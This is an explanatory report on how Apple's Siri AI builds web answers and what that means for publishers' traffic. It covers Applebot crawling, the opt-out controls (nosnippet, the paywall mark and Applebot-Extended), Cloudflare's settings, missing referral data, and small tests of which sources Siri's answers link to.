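# Siri AI's web answers and publishers' traffic after iOS 27

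## What Siri AI is and why its answers matter to websites

Apple released Siri AI, the rebuilt version of its voice assistant, on 14 September 2026. In *Apple ships Siri AI today but not in the EU or China*, published that day on the online advertising news site PPC Land, Rijo (2026) observed that people had gained another place to get answers without opening a web page and that publishers get no report of clicks from it. A publisher here is anyone who runs a website for readers, from a national newspaper to one person with a travel blog. Siri AI writes many of its answers from information on these sites, and the worry is that a reader who already has the answer has less reason to visit the page it came from.

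### The exchange of content for visits

Much of the web relies on an exchange, based more on habit than on contract, in which publishers let search engines copy their pages and get visitors in return. A search engine runs a crawler, a program that fetches web pages and copies them into an index. When somebody searches, the engine shows links to the pages that seem to fit. Some people follow the links, and publishers earn money from them, mostly by showing them advertisements and selling subscriptions to a few of them.

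Suppose a parent in Toronto searches Google for things to do in Lisbon with a toddler, and a small travel blog has a page on the subject. Google's crawler fetched the page some weeks ago, so a link to it appears in the results. That appearance counts as an impression, whether or not the parent clicks. If the parent clicks the link, the blog receives a referral, which is a visit through a link on another site or in an app. The browser may also send the blog a referrer, a label that identifies where the visitor came from, and the blog's traffic software then records the visit as coming from Google. When the label is missing, the software usually records the visit as "direct", as it does for people who type in the blog's address, so the publisher may not know where the visit came from.

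The click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions. For example, if Google showed the Lisbon page 1,000 times in a month and 40 people clicked, the rate would be 4 per cent. Visits from search equal impressions multiplied by this rate, and impressions and the rate can move in opposite directions. If the page appeared 1,500 times the next month but the rate fell to 2 per cent, more people would see the blog's name but only 30 would visit. The total number of visits alone doesn't show whether impressions, the rate or both changed.

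The parent may also find enough on the results page and open nothing. This is called a zero-click search. Such searches are older than generative AI, because search engines have long shown the weather, match scores and dictionary definitions directly. Google's AI Overview, an AI-written summary that appears alongside the ordinary links on some results pages, does the same for questions that used to need a whole article. In AI Mode, Google's conversational search, an AI answer replaces the usual list of links. In both cases, the blog may have supplied the substance of what the parent reads, but it earns from that only if the parent clicks through.

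A publisher loses the visits that would have happened without the AI answer. Counting searches that end without a click does not measure that loss, because not every such search is a lost visit. Someone who wanted only an opening time might have looked at a page for no more than two seconds, or might not have searched at all.

With Siri AI, the parent in Toronto need not go to a search engine in the first place.

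### What Apple released

Apple first showed a more personal Siri at its developers' conference in 2024 and built much of its iPhone 16 marketing around it, but postponed the features in March 2025 while it rebuilt the underlying software. The Keyword reports that Apple settled with iPhone 16 buyers over the delay for $250 million in December 2025. Apple introduced the rebuilt assistant as Siri AI on 8 June 2026 and released it as an English-language beta on 14 September, with iOS 27 and the matching systems for its other devices.

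Siri AI can search a user's own messages, mail and photos, respond to what is on the screen, and carry out tasks inside apps. It can also "go out to the web", as Apple puts it, for current information and generate an answer from it, which this report calls a world-knowledge answer. Apple's examples are ordinary questions, such as the next solar eclipse and a musician's tour dates, which Apple (2026) mentioned in June. The September announcement, reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026), includes a football score, tips for planning a holiday, and the best coffee in an unfamiliar city.

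World-knowledge answers, such as a reply to a question about a holiday, matter most to publishers because they can replace a visit to a website. When Siri AI finds a recipe in an old email, no website is involved. When it reads the screen, the user has usually visited the site already. In Apple's example, a user looking at a sports team's website asks Siri to add the home games to a calendar. That user may leave the site sooner than before. Rijo calls Apple's September examples commercial queries of the sort that used to produce a click. That seems right for the holiday and the coffee, but less so for the football score, which search engines were already showing on their own pages.

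Apple has also made the assistant available across its devices. iPhone users can say "Hey Siri", press the side button, or swipe down from the Dynamic Island, the black cut-out at the top of the screen. On the iPad and the Mac, Siri AI is built into Spotlight, the system's search field, which people used mainly to find files and apps but which now also takes open questions. The assistant also works through the Apple Watch, AirPods and CarPlay, Apple's system for car dashboards. These uses probably differ a good deal in how much traffic they take from publishers. A driver asking a question through CarPlay could hardly have opened a web page anyway, whereas a person typing into Spotlight might well have used the browser one click away.

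There is also a new Siri app, which stores past conversations and syncs them between a user's devices. Users can follow almost any answer with another question. A follow-up about Lisbon, such as "which of those is open on Mondays?", might once have been a second search with a second set of links.

Viticci (2026) had spent a month with test versions of Siri AI when the public beta opened in July. In *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*, he found the models well behind those of the leading AI companies, closer to what those companies offered two years earlier. He also ran into technical faults and gave up on using Siri AI for long research tasks. But he judged it a "user-friendly experience designed for the masses", expected it to be a big success, and saw it as a threat to the free version of ChatGPT. This is one reviewer's forecast based on unfinished software. If he is right about the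 audience, though, the typical user is someone with a quick everyday question, and such questions are a large part of what people bring to search engines.

### Google's part in the models

Siri AI runs on Apple Foundation Models. Some of these run on the device and others on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for requests that need more computing power. Apple promises that it neither stores nor can see the personal data in those requests. Apple's June announcement does not mention Google, but the two companies had confirmed a multiyear agreement on 12 January 2026, in a joint statement that called Google's technology "the most capable foundation for Apple Foundation Models". They did not disclose the terms. Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) traces the often-quoted figure, that Apple would pay Google about $1 billion a year, to Bloomberg's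 reporting in late 2025, before the deal was final.

Reports differ in how they describe Google's contribution. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports that Apple used Google's Gemini models in training the models behind Siri AI. The Korean journalist 황 (2026), covering Apple's September announcement in *애플 '시리 AI' 마침내 출격⋯10월 한국어 지원*, wrote that Apple worked with Google to develop custom models that use Gemini. The two descriptions are compatible, and neither describes Siri AI as simply Google's chatbot under the Siri name.

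A language model writes the answer, but a search index determines which pages the model can use. The joint statement is about models, and it gives no reason to think that Siri AI takes its web answers from Google Search, or that a page that does well in an AI Overview will also appear in Siri.

### Who can use it

Siri AI needs fairly recent hardware. Apple's June list included the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max and every model from the iPhone 16 on, but not the standard iPhone 15, three years old in September 2026. It also included iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or later, the iPad mini with the A17 Pro chip, the MacBook Neo and the Vision Pro headset. Apple Watches from the Series 9, Ultra 2 and SE 3 on qualify if a suitable iPhone is nearby. Apple has since added its new autumn products, and Christoffel (2026) keeps a fuller list in *Siri AI is available on newer Apple devices only*.

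Siri AI worked only in English for the first six weeks. French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish followed on 26 October with version 27.2 of Apple's operating systems, a date that Apple's *Newsroom* confirms. *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's announcement, which promised traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year. German is the notable gap, and Nicolas (2026) complained about it from Germany the morning after in *Siri AI*. Italian, Dutch, Danish, Swedish and simplified Chinese have no date either, although Apple's other AI features already work in all of them.

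Children under 13 can't use the assistant. Everyone else faces a daily limit on features that depend on Apple's servers, including Siri AI. Blake (2026) reports in *Siri AI Now Works in French and Four More Languages* that Apple says the limit varies with the complexity of the request and the demand on the system, and that the company will later sell wider access. Apple has not said how many requests a day the limit allows. Without that number, it is hard to tell how many searches Siri AI could replace, because a low limit would send people back to a search engine by the afternoon, while a high one would make no difference to most of them.

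### China and the European Union

In China Siri AI was missing altogether at launch, while Apple worked through the regulatory requirements there.

In the European Union, Siri AI is unavailable on the iPhone, the iPad and the Apple Watch, but Apple announced it for the Mac and the Vision Pro from the start, in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026). Headlines, including PPC Land's, oversimplify this. Apple's main announcement, published the same day as the EU statement, promised Siri AI to watch owners in the EU, and MacRumors' *New Siri AI Features Won't Be Available in EU Later This Year* (2026) repeated the promise, which caused some confusion. According to Apple's EU statement, the watch needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI, and no iPhone in the EU has it. Apple's October announcement lists the watch among the exclusions.

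The Mac version was in use by early October. *Siri AI* (Aymeric, 2026) reported that the assistant was answering on Macs sold in Europe, and in French, even though Apple's official date for French was still three weeks away.

Apple blames the delay on the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. Apple says that regulators would have forced it to open users' private data and control of their apps to any competing assistant, and that they rejected a plan to phase in a safer form of access over 18 months. The European Commission disputes this. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that nothing in the law prevents the launch, that the decision was Apple's alone, and that Apple had actually asked for an 18-month exemption (quoted in Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*).

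Neither side had moved much by the autumn. Apple's newsroom had listed no EU launch of Siri AI on the iPhone by mid-November. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that Mark Gurman of Bloomberg thought in early October that a further delay of about five months was the best case. That would mean March 2027 at the earliest.

These exclusions apply to the people asking questions, so they only partly protect European publishers. Few of a Madrid newspaper's readers in Spain can use Siri AI, because they would need a Mac or a headset, but its readers in Mexico can use it on their phones. A German-language site is better protected because its readers can't yet use Siri AI in German anywhere.

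The number of people who use Siri AI is unclear. Rijo places it on "the lock screen of a billion phones" but gives no source, and the figure can only be a loose count of iPhones. That count includes owners of older models, iPhone users in China and the EU, and people whose language is not yet supported, none of whom can use Siri AI. Some of the remaining users will keep using Siri only for simple tasks such as setting timers.

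## How a web page gets into a Siri answer, and how a site can keep it out

Apple's web crawler, Applebot, collects pages for use in Siri, Spotlight and Safari. Most of what outsiders know about how a page gets into a Siri answer comes from one support page, *About Applebot*, which Apple revised on 8 June 2026, the day it announced Siri AI. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told reporters a little more that afternoon.

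### From the crawl to the answer

The process begins with robots.txt, a text file in which a site lists what crawlers may fetch. If the file allows it, Apple's crawler, Applebot, fetches the page and may also render it in a browser, running the page's scripts. If the site blocks those scripts, the rendered page may be missing content. Site owners can recognise Applebot in their server logs because its IP addresses resolve to names ending in applebot.apple.com. They can't set its pace, because it ignores the crawl-delay line that some sites put in robots.txt, but it slows down on its own when a server has trouble responding.

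Apple then indexes the page. It lists five factors that may affect how search results are ranked, without saying how much each counts: how users engage with the results, how well a page matches the search terms, the number and quality of links to it, the user's rough location, and the page's design. Apple had already published this list by April 2024, two years before Siri AI, so it describes ordinary search results. Apple has not said whether it uses the same ranking to choose pages for AI answers.

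When someone asks Siri a question, the operating system's System Orchestrator decides whether the device can handle it alone or should pass it to Apple's servers. For current events and other general knowledge, Siri consults what Craig Federighi called "Apple's World Knowledge Service", according to 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*.

Some Siri answers include no web sources. In *How Siri AI Could Change Search*, Lara (2026) tried eight office-furniture queries on a test version in June. Two of them, "Staples office chairs" and a question about where to buy office supplies nearby, produced an Apple Maps card and no web sources. When Lara followed up a question about chairs for tall people with a height and a $400 budget, Siri changed both its recommendations and its sources, so a follow-up question can apparently make Siri choose different pages.

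The model then receives text from the web along with the question, as context for its answer. Apple says it may use Applebot's data this way, and gives "broad world knowledge questions in Siri and Search" as the example. Unlike training, this does not change the model, and the page is used only for the current answer or conversation. Apple says the finished answer "may include links to sources and websites used to help generate the answer". Search Engine Journal, a trade site for search marketers, noted in June that Apple had not explained when or how often the links appear.

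Apple documents that it crawls and indexes pages, uses them as context for answers, and may link to them. It does not say how many pages the model receives, whether the model receives them whole or in extracts, or whether Siri works from stored copies. Fox's *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (2026) places Siri among the services that build answers from pages already in an index, without visiting the site when the user asks. Apple's wording is consistent with this, since it refers throughout to data that Applebot has crawled. If Fox is right, a publisher's server log shows when Applebot visited but not when Siri used the page.

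### Whose index Siri searches

Google helped Apple build the models, but Federighi said that Apple does not "use Google Search or anything like that as the foundation of our system". He said Apple had built the World Knowledge Service over many years.

Earlier reports support him. Bloomberg's *Apple Planning AI Web Search Tool for Siri to Rival OpenAI* (2025) described a web search system that Apple was developing under the internal name World Knowledge Answers. According to PPC Land's reference entry on Applebot, a developer noticed the crawler in his logs in November 2014, and Apple confirmed its existence the following May, when Siri relied on Microsoft's Bing and on Wolfram Alpha, a service that computes answers to factual questions.

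Trade guides state as fact that Siri AI uses Apple's own web index, though Lara gives no source for this. The claim is probably right. Federighi did not name Applebot's index, but Apple's support page lists Applebot's data as material for these answers. The simplest reading of the two statements together is that the World Knowledge Service draws on that index. The word "foundation" does not rule out other suppliers.

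Applebot crawls fewer pages than Google's crawler, Googlebot. PPC Land reports that Googlebot reached nearly 15 times as many different addresses as Applebot over two months, according to figures from Cloudflare, whose network carries the traffic of many websites. Apple's index is still large, since the company's 2025 technical report described crawling hundreds of billions of pages, but it may lack some pages that Google has indexed.

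### What Apple changed in June and September

Search Engine Roundtable, a news site about search engines, went through the June revision passage by passage. Apple added the statement that AI models may use crawled pages as context, the remark about links, a rule for paywalled pages and the line on crawl-delay. It also explained how to send instructions for files such as PDFs. The nosnippet tag had long kept a page's description out of search results, and from June it also kept the page out of Siri's AI answers. Sites that had adopted the tag to hide descriptions therefore opted out of the answers too, perhaps without knowing.

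The use of pages in live answers was new in June 2026. Apple had offered a way to refuse training since June 2024, when Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Updates Applebot Docs With Applebot-Extended, Reverse DNS & More* covered its introduction, although PPC Land (2026) reported that Apple's language on training was also new.

Apple made one more addition on the first weekend of September, shortly before iOS 27 came out. It promised that a site would not rank lower in Apple's search results for refusing training, which sites do by naming Applebot-Extended in robots.txt. Search Engine Roundtable's *Site Rules For Applebot-Extended Are Not Considered In Ranking For Search* (2026) takes its headline from the new sentence. The sentence does not mention nosnippet.

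### The four controls

A site has four main ways to limit what Apple does with its pages, and each has a different cost.

| What the site does | Can Apple train on new copies? | Can Siri write answers from the page? | Does the page appear in ordinary results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallows Applebot-Extended in robots.txt | No | Yes | Yes, with no effect on ranking |
| Adds nosnippet to the page | Yes | No | Yes, but with the title only |
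| Marks the page as paywalled | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disallows Applebot in robots.txt | No, because Applebot fetches none | No | No |

The two controls work independently, so a publisher that wants to keep its pages out of both Siri's answers and model training has to add nosnippet and also refuse training in robots.txt. Nosnippet works only if the site allows Applebot to crawl its pages, because the crawler has to fetch a page to find the tag. Refusing training doesn't remove a page from a model already trained on it.

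Nosnippet applies to a whole page, so a newspaper can't use it to offer Siri the first two paragraphs of an article and withhold the rest. Bing has had a tag for withholding parts of a page since October 2025, but Apple lists no equivalent. Apple accepts the paywall mark, `"isAccessibleForFree": false` in a page's structured data, for subscription and metered pages, but also only for the whole page. Free sites would be unwise to use it, because other companies' software reads the same mark and would identify the page as paid.

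Many sites have set rules for Applebot without meaning to. If a robots.txt file mentions Googlebot but not Applebot, Apple's crawler follows the instructions for Googlebot. A site that shut Google out of its archive years ago may have shut Apple out as well. PPC Land says this fallback does not extend to Applebot-Extended, so a site that has never named Applebot-Extended allows training by default.

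### A recipe site that wants listings but no AI answers

Suppose the owner of a baking site wants its recipes to appear in Spotlight and Safari but doesn't want Siri to give away the ingredients and the method. The owner puts one line in the head of each recipe page, the part of the code that visitors don't see:

```
<meta name="applebot" content="nosnippet">
```

The name "applebot" limits the instruction to Apple. If the name were "robots", the line would apply to every crawler that supports the tag. Google would then remove the description from the page's ordinary listing and keep the page out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, which the owner may not want.

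If the site also offers recipe cards as PDFs, they have no head to put the tag in. The server sends the instruction along with the file:

```
X-Robots-Tag: applebot: nosnippet
```

The owner would also rather not help train Apple's models, so robots.txt gets four lines:

```
User-agent: Applebot
Allow: /

User-agent: Applebot-Extended
Disallow: /
```

The first pair lets Applebot crawl the site. An explicit rule is useful because Apple doesn't explain whether a file that names only Applebot-Extended counts as mentioning Applebot. The rule also stops Applebot from falling back on Googlebot's rules, so if the owner has been keeping Googlebot out of a folder of drafts, for example, Applebot now needs its own line for that folder.

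Someone who types "lemon drizzle cake" into Spotlight can still find the page, but sees only its title and must decide from that whether to open it. The home page doesn't need the tag and can keep its description. The tag takes effect on each recipe only after Applebot fetches the page again, and Apple gives no timetable for that.

The tag keeps this site's recipe out of the answer, but Siri can still use another site's page to answer the question about lemon drizzle cake.

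### Applebot's new addresses

In August 2026, people who watch crawlers thought Apple was preparing for the launch. Apple publishes a list of Applebot's internet addresses so that sites can tell the real crawler from imitators. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Adds Thousands Of New IP Addresses For Applebot To Crawl From* (2026) reported on 17 August that the list had grown from 2,400 addresses to 7,056. Ryan Siddle, who had posted the change on LinkedIn, wrote that "something big might be about to happen" and compared it to the way OpenAI adds addresses before a new model.

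The list doesn't show that Apple was crawling more, even though Siri AI arrived four weeks later, because a crawler can send the same number of requests from more addresses. PPC Land acknowledges this but still reads the change as a sign that Apple intends to spread its requests more widely. The list was also incomplete to begin with. Apple's own example address, 17.58.101.179, falls outside every range in the published file, so some of the additions could be addresses that Applebot was already using. A publisher can check whether Applebot visits more often by counting its requests in the server log.

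### Who blocks Applebot

For much of the summer, Cloudflare looked likely to block Apple's crawler, Applebot, from many sites. Cloudflare lets customers block AI crawlers with a switch, but Applebot collects pages for both search and training. In July, Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* announced that from 15 September any customer who blocked training would also block Applebot, Googlebot and Bingbot. Cloudflare also planned to block training by default on new customers' pages that carried advertisements. Those pages could have lost their listings on Apple's devices and Google without the site owners having chosen to block anything.

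Cloudflare dropped the plan. On the planned date, the day after Siri AI's release, it instead introduced a setting named Disallow AI Training (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*). The setting adds a refusal of AI training to the site's robots.txt but still lets all three crawlers fetch pages for search. Blaze Commerce's *What changed in Cloudflare on September 15, 2026* adds that Cloudflare moved existing sites onto this setting. So the expected default does not block Applebot.

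A customer can still do so by choosing the stricter setting, Block. Before September, Block spared crawlers that also served search. Now it stops them completely, so someone who picks it to avoid AI training also gives up Apple's search listings. The milder setting refuses only training, so Siri can still write answers from the site's pages unless they also carry nosnippet or the paywall mark. This setting also depends on Apple keeping its word about pages that Applebot has already fetched. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Apple and Google honour such refusals, while Bing's support is still to come.

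It is harder to establish how many publishers block Apple, because the best counts are two years old and cover only Applebot-Extended. In a survey by the data journalist Ben Welsh, cited by PPC Land, 294 of 1,167 mostly English-language news sites (about a quarter) disallowed it, while more than half disallowed OpenAI's crawler. Originality AI and Dark Visitors put the share of high-traffic sites of all kinds that disallowed Applebot-Extended at 6 to 7 per cent in August 2024. The difference is plausible, since news organisations have been the quickest to object to AI training.

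Newer figures are higher but less specific. Rijo reports that 17 per cent of Cloudflare's sites block AI training and under 1 per cent block search crawlers. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* found in September 2026 that nearly 40 per cent of the world's top sites were closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt. Zyte sells web-scraping tools, and its figure is not specific to Applebot. Some large publishers have gone further than robots.txt rules for individual crawlers. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and *Time* now block all AI bots except those on an approved list.

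None of these counts covers nosnippet, the tag that keeps a free page out of Siri's answers. A publisher may well have disallowed Applebot-Extended in 2024 and believe that this keeps its pages out of those answers.

Refusing AI training should get simpler in 2027. CNA's *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (2026) describes a plan to replace the separate lines for each company's crawler with one standard instruction. Fox names Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Apple, as the companies that have promised to follow it. Until Apple joins, sites will still need the lines for Applebot-Extended.

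### Whether to opt out

A site that keeps its pages out of Siri's answers loses any visits that links in those answers would have brought. If it uses nosnippet, it also loses the descriptions in its ordinary Apple listings, which probably reduces clicks. But it may regain readers who would have been content with Siri's answer and now have to open the page. Opting out raises traffic only if the site regains more visits than it loses.

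The baking site probably gains almost nothing from the tag, because Siri can use plenty of other lemon cake recipes. The tag does stop Apple from using the recipe for free, which the owner may object to, but it is unlikely to bring readers back. A newspaper with an exclusive investigation, or a reviewer who has tested forty pushchairs, has a better reason to use the tag, because no other page has quite the same information. Even then, other sites often summarise such work within hours, and Siri can use the summaries.

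Research on blocking AI crawlers gives only rough guidance here. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School that found news publishers lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking them. That result concerns AI crawlers in general, and a publisher can keep its pages out of Siri's answers without blocking any crawler. PPC Land also cites a study by the marketing software company BuzzStream, in which AI systems usually went on citing publishers that had blocked their crawlers, because the systems could draw on older indexes or search results. As written, Apple's promise about nosnippet goes further than a crawler block, because it covers how a page is used as well as whether it is fetched.

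No published figure shows how many visits Siri's links bring, so a publisher can't work out how many it would lose by keeping its pages out. Subscription sites have the easiest decision. The paywall mark keeps their articles out of the answers, and Apple doesn't mention that they would lose the description. A newspaper that hopes to sell Apple access, as some already do, also has a reason not to give the same articles away. For free sites the choice is closer to a guess, but they can reverse it. If the owner of the baking site removes the tag, Siri can use the recipes again after Applebot's next visit. Training is harder to undo, which is a reason to decide on the rule for Applebot-Extended first.

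## What publishers can and cannot see: links, clicks and missing reports

Apple does not tell publishers how often Siri AI uses their pages, what people asked, or how many of them followed a link. Rijo pointed out this lack of reporting on the day of the release, and wrote that Siri uses material crawled by Apple to answer commercial questions that used to send people to websites.

### PPC Land's argument

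Rijo says the commercial questions in Apple's publicity "historically produced a click", but gives no numbers to show it. The claim is hard to dispute for holiday planning. It is less obvious for finding the best coffee in an unfamiliar city, because Siri may not use web pages to answer that question. When Lara asked about office supplies nearby, Siri showed only an Apple Maps card. If Siri treats coffee the same way, a local food blog would lose a reader to Apple Maps even if it had put nosnippet on every page.

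So Rijo's point about crawling probably doesn't apply to some of the commercial questions. Apple's crawler documentation supports the point for answers that Siri does write from the web, although Apple says only that it may use pages this way.

The lack of figures is the best-supported part of the argument. Rijo found "no impression count, no query report and no citation dashboard" for Siri's answers. An impression count would show the Lisbon travel blog how often Siri had displayed its link. A query report would list what people had asked, and a citation dashboard would show which of the blog's pages Siri had named as sources. Search Engine Journal had pointed out the same gap in June, noting that a site would have the same data whether it appeared in Siri's answers every day or never.

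On 30 November, Apple announced that it would pay some news publishers for material used in Siri's answers. But GeekRadar's *Apple signs news publishers for Siri AI* (2026) notes that the announcement contains no figures for the traffic that publishers receive. Neither that article nor Scire's *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers* (2026) mentions a new reporting tool. Apple presumably keeps some internal count of how much Siri uses each publisher's work, since the payments will reportedly depend on it.

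PPC Land says in a subheading that Siri "reports no clicks at all", but this doesn't establish that Siri sends publishers no readers. Many of its answers contain links, and people probably tap some of them. Publishers just can't tell how many readers Siri sends them. As background, Rijo cites a randomised experiment with 1,065 Chrome users, but it tested Google's AI Overviews, not Siri.

Rijo's "billion phones" can't replace the missing numbers either, because it must include many phones that can't run Siri AI. Even an exact count of the phones that can run it wouldn't measure how often their owners ask Siri something that a website could have answered.

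### What Google and Microsoft tell site owners

Google shows site owners how their pages do in its search results through a free tool, Search Console. In June 2026 it announced separate reports for its AI features, and on 31 August it opened them to every site, Southern (2026) reported in *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide*. That autumn the reports showed impressions in AI Overviews and AI Mode by page, country, device and date, but no clicks or queries, according to *Search Console AI Report* (Satish M, 2026). The owner of the Lisbon blog could learn that Google's AI answers had linked to the toddler page 300 times in Canada, but not whether anyone had clicked the link.

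Rijo's comparison of Apple with Google on that basis is now out of date, because Apple has fallen further behind since September. Schwartz (2026), in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, reports that Google began adding clicks and click-through rates on 1 December. Google still withholds individual queries, because so many are unique that showing them could breach users' privacy. It will instead group them by topic, a feature that Southern (2026), in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*, describes as still to come.

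When Google released the new data, it also said that its AI features send "billions of clicks to the web every week", and that half of the sites that appear in them daily get a higher click-through rate there than from Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, checked a group of websites the same day and found that most did not get a higher rate from the AI features. Between the two periods compared, AI impressions in Search had risen on every site, while click-through rates had fallen on most. Wilson-Beales grants that these sites are not a fair sample of the web, and the results don't contradict Google's claim, which covered only half of sites.

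A site can do well on Google's measure and still lose readers. Suppose the Lisbon page used to get 40 visits a month from 1,000 appearances in Google's results, and Google then starts showing AI Overviews for these searches. In 200 of them, the Overview links to the page and 10 people click, a rate of 5 per cent. In the other 800, the Overview links elsewhere, and the page's ordinary listing further down gets 20 clicks. The page's click rate in AI Overviews is then well above its 3 per cent rate in Search as a whole, but its monthly visits have fallen by a quarter, from 40 to 30. Wilson-Beales says more generally that the reports can't show how much traffic AI has displaced.

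The new figures still help a publisher decide whether to keep its pages out of Google's AI answers, because they show how many visits it would lose. Publishers have no such figures for Siri.

Microsoft reports citations in both Bing Webmaster Tools, its counterpart to Search Console, and Clarity, which site owners use to study their visitors' behaviour. According to Lara, the AI Performance report in Bing Webmaster Tools shows when Bing's AI summaries and Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, have cited a site's pages. It also shows the site's share of citations and the queries that led to them.

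Lara suggests using the Bing report as a rough guide to Siri, arguing that patterns "tend to rhyme across engines". This is weak support, because Siri has its own index and Lara does not compare Siri's citations with Bing's. In June, Search Engine Journal gave a similar warning about Google's Gemini, saying that nothing published connected a page's visibility in Gemini with its visibility in Siri.

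Lara also suggests watching Search Console for pages whose impressions hold steady while their clicks fall, which is a reasonable sign that an AI Overview is satisfying readers. This doesn't work for Siri, because a question that goes to Siri never reaches Google, so Google records neither an impression nor a click. The blog's charts would show both numbers falling, just as they would if fewer people were planning trips to Lisbon.

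### Where Siri's links lead

Early testers mostly found sources in Siri's written answers. iDrop News' *Siri Finally Grows Up* reports that the June test version gave accurate answers, with source links, to questions about biblical references, accounting principles and guest appearances in 1990s sitcoms. Lara's written answers about chairs and desks came with a Sources panel.

Lara also looked at which sites were in the panel. For "best office chair for tall people", Siri recommended expensive models, including ones from Herman Miller and Steelcase, but its dozen sources were review sites and buying guides. Neither manufacturer's product pages were among them. A question about adjusting the depth of a seat brought up only instructional guides. When Lara named a shop, in "standing desks at Staples", Siri did cite pages belonging to retailers, including Staples Advantage. (Lara manages search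 traffic for Staples, which explains the choice of subject.)

On this evidence, a site that reviews chairs has a fair chance of getting a link. But it shares the panel with eleven others, and users already know which chairs Siri recommends, so some will go straight to a shop.

Siri AI's links were much worse for news questions in Scire's test for Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism. Scire asked three questions on 30 November, the day Apple announced its payments to publishers, and thought the answers themselves were reasonably good.

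In response to one request for news around Boston, Siri linked to the homepages of *The Boston Globe* and the city's CBS and NBC stations. A reader who wanted more on a story would have had to find it there, and GeekRadar points out that a homepage may have a different lead story a few hours later.

Asked for the day's top news, Siri named five subjects: the end of the 2026 hurricane season, Amazon's re:Invent conference, the collapse of unity government talks in Israel, a White House statement on export controls for Nvidia's chips, and reports that Kim Jong Un would visit China. It gave two links in total, one to a USA Today Co. article on Yahoo News and the other to a DailyAI roundup. Their web addresses suggest that the first was a page of live updates from Florida and the second a briefing on AI. These pages may well have covered the hurricanes and the chips, but they seem unlikely sources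 for the Israeli talks or Kim's travel plans.

Siri's top three stories of the weekend were the seizure of United Fidelity Bank, Iranian threats to American data centres, and Spain's political shift to the right. It gave no links for any of these stories. Its only two links led to an item on a South African news site about South Africa taking over the presidency of a UN conference, and to a press release about a supply-chain index.

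Siri gave seven links in three answers. One was to USA Today Co.'s work, but it takes readers to Yahoo News, even though *USA Today* and several of the company's local papers are among the publishers that Apple has signed. Yahoo's traffic software records the visit instead of *USA Today*'s, so the newspaper would miss this reader if it counted visits from Siri on its own site.

The weekend answer is also hard to reconcile with Apple's announcement that "responses include links to the sources referenced to generate the answer". In June, Apple had said on its crawler page only that answers "may include" links, which fits Scire's results better.

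Siri's answers to three questions show that it sometimes reports news without linking to a source, and that a link may lead to a homepage or to another company's site. Three answers are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens. One of them had no link for any of its main stories. If the three questions were a random sample of news questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of such answers would run from about 1 to 91 per cent. The sample was not random, because one person asked all three questions on one day, and all were broad requests for a roundup. Somebody who asks about a single event may get better links.

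For the same reason, the difference between Lara's results and Scire's is hard to interpret. It could reflect the subject, the breadth of the questions, or changes Apple made between June and November. Larger tests since the release have not examined Siri's links. For example, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) describes 125 requests that the technology journalist David Pogue tried in order to test Siri's abilities. Lara's eight queries still seem to be the largest published check of what Siri cites.

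For a better check on its own pages, a publisher could follow Lara's recommendation to ask the assistant a fixed list of questions on a schedule and record whether each answer recommends or cites the site. If the Lisbon blog asked 100 questions about travelling with children and Siri linked to it in 30 answers, the blog could be fairly confident that the true rate for such questions was between 21 and 40 per cent. It would need to vary the phone and the location, because Siri's answers differ with both. It still wouldn't know how many people ask these questions, or how many of them tap the link.

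### How a website learns where a visitor came from

When someone taps a link in a Siri answer, the publisher can recognise that the visit came from Siri only if it carries information about its origin. The referrer provides this information, but it is often missing. A link's code can include the instruction "noreferrer", which tells the browser not to send the referrer, and a phone app that opens a link in the browser may not pass on the link's origin. Ahrefs' *AI Assistants Are Breaking Web Analytics and Hurting Their Future* describes one type of ChatGPT link that had the noreferrer instruction in one account but not in another.

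A company can also add a tag to the end of the link's address. ChatGPT adds this one to many of its links:

```
?utm_source=chatgpt.com
```

The tag reaches the website as part of the address, so it works even when the referrer is missing.

SearchPilot's *How does AI traffic show up in analytics* (2026) compares the main assistants as of mid-2026. Visits from the phone apps of ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's assistant, almost always arrived without a referrer and were counted as direct. The same was true of about 91 per cent of visits from Google's Gemini app, but only about 30 per cent of those from the app of Perplexity, an AI search service. SearchPilot compiled these findings from other companies' research, partly with AI agents, and warns that the details change quickly. Gemini, for example, now tags its links, as Montti reported on 1 October in *Google Gemini Adds UTM Parameters For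 Referral Attribution* (2026).

SearchPilot's table does not include Siri. In June, Search Engine Journal noted that Apple had said nothing about referrers, and hoped testers would find out whether Siri's links opened in Safari and whether the visits arrived with a label. No published test appears to have answered these questions since. Other assistants' phone apps suggest that many visits from Siri count as direct, but this is a guess. Perplexity's results show that an app can pass on the label, and Apple is better placed than most to do so because it makes both Siri and Safari.

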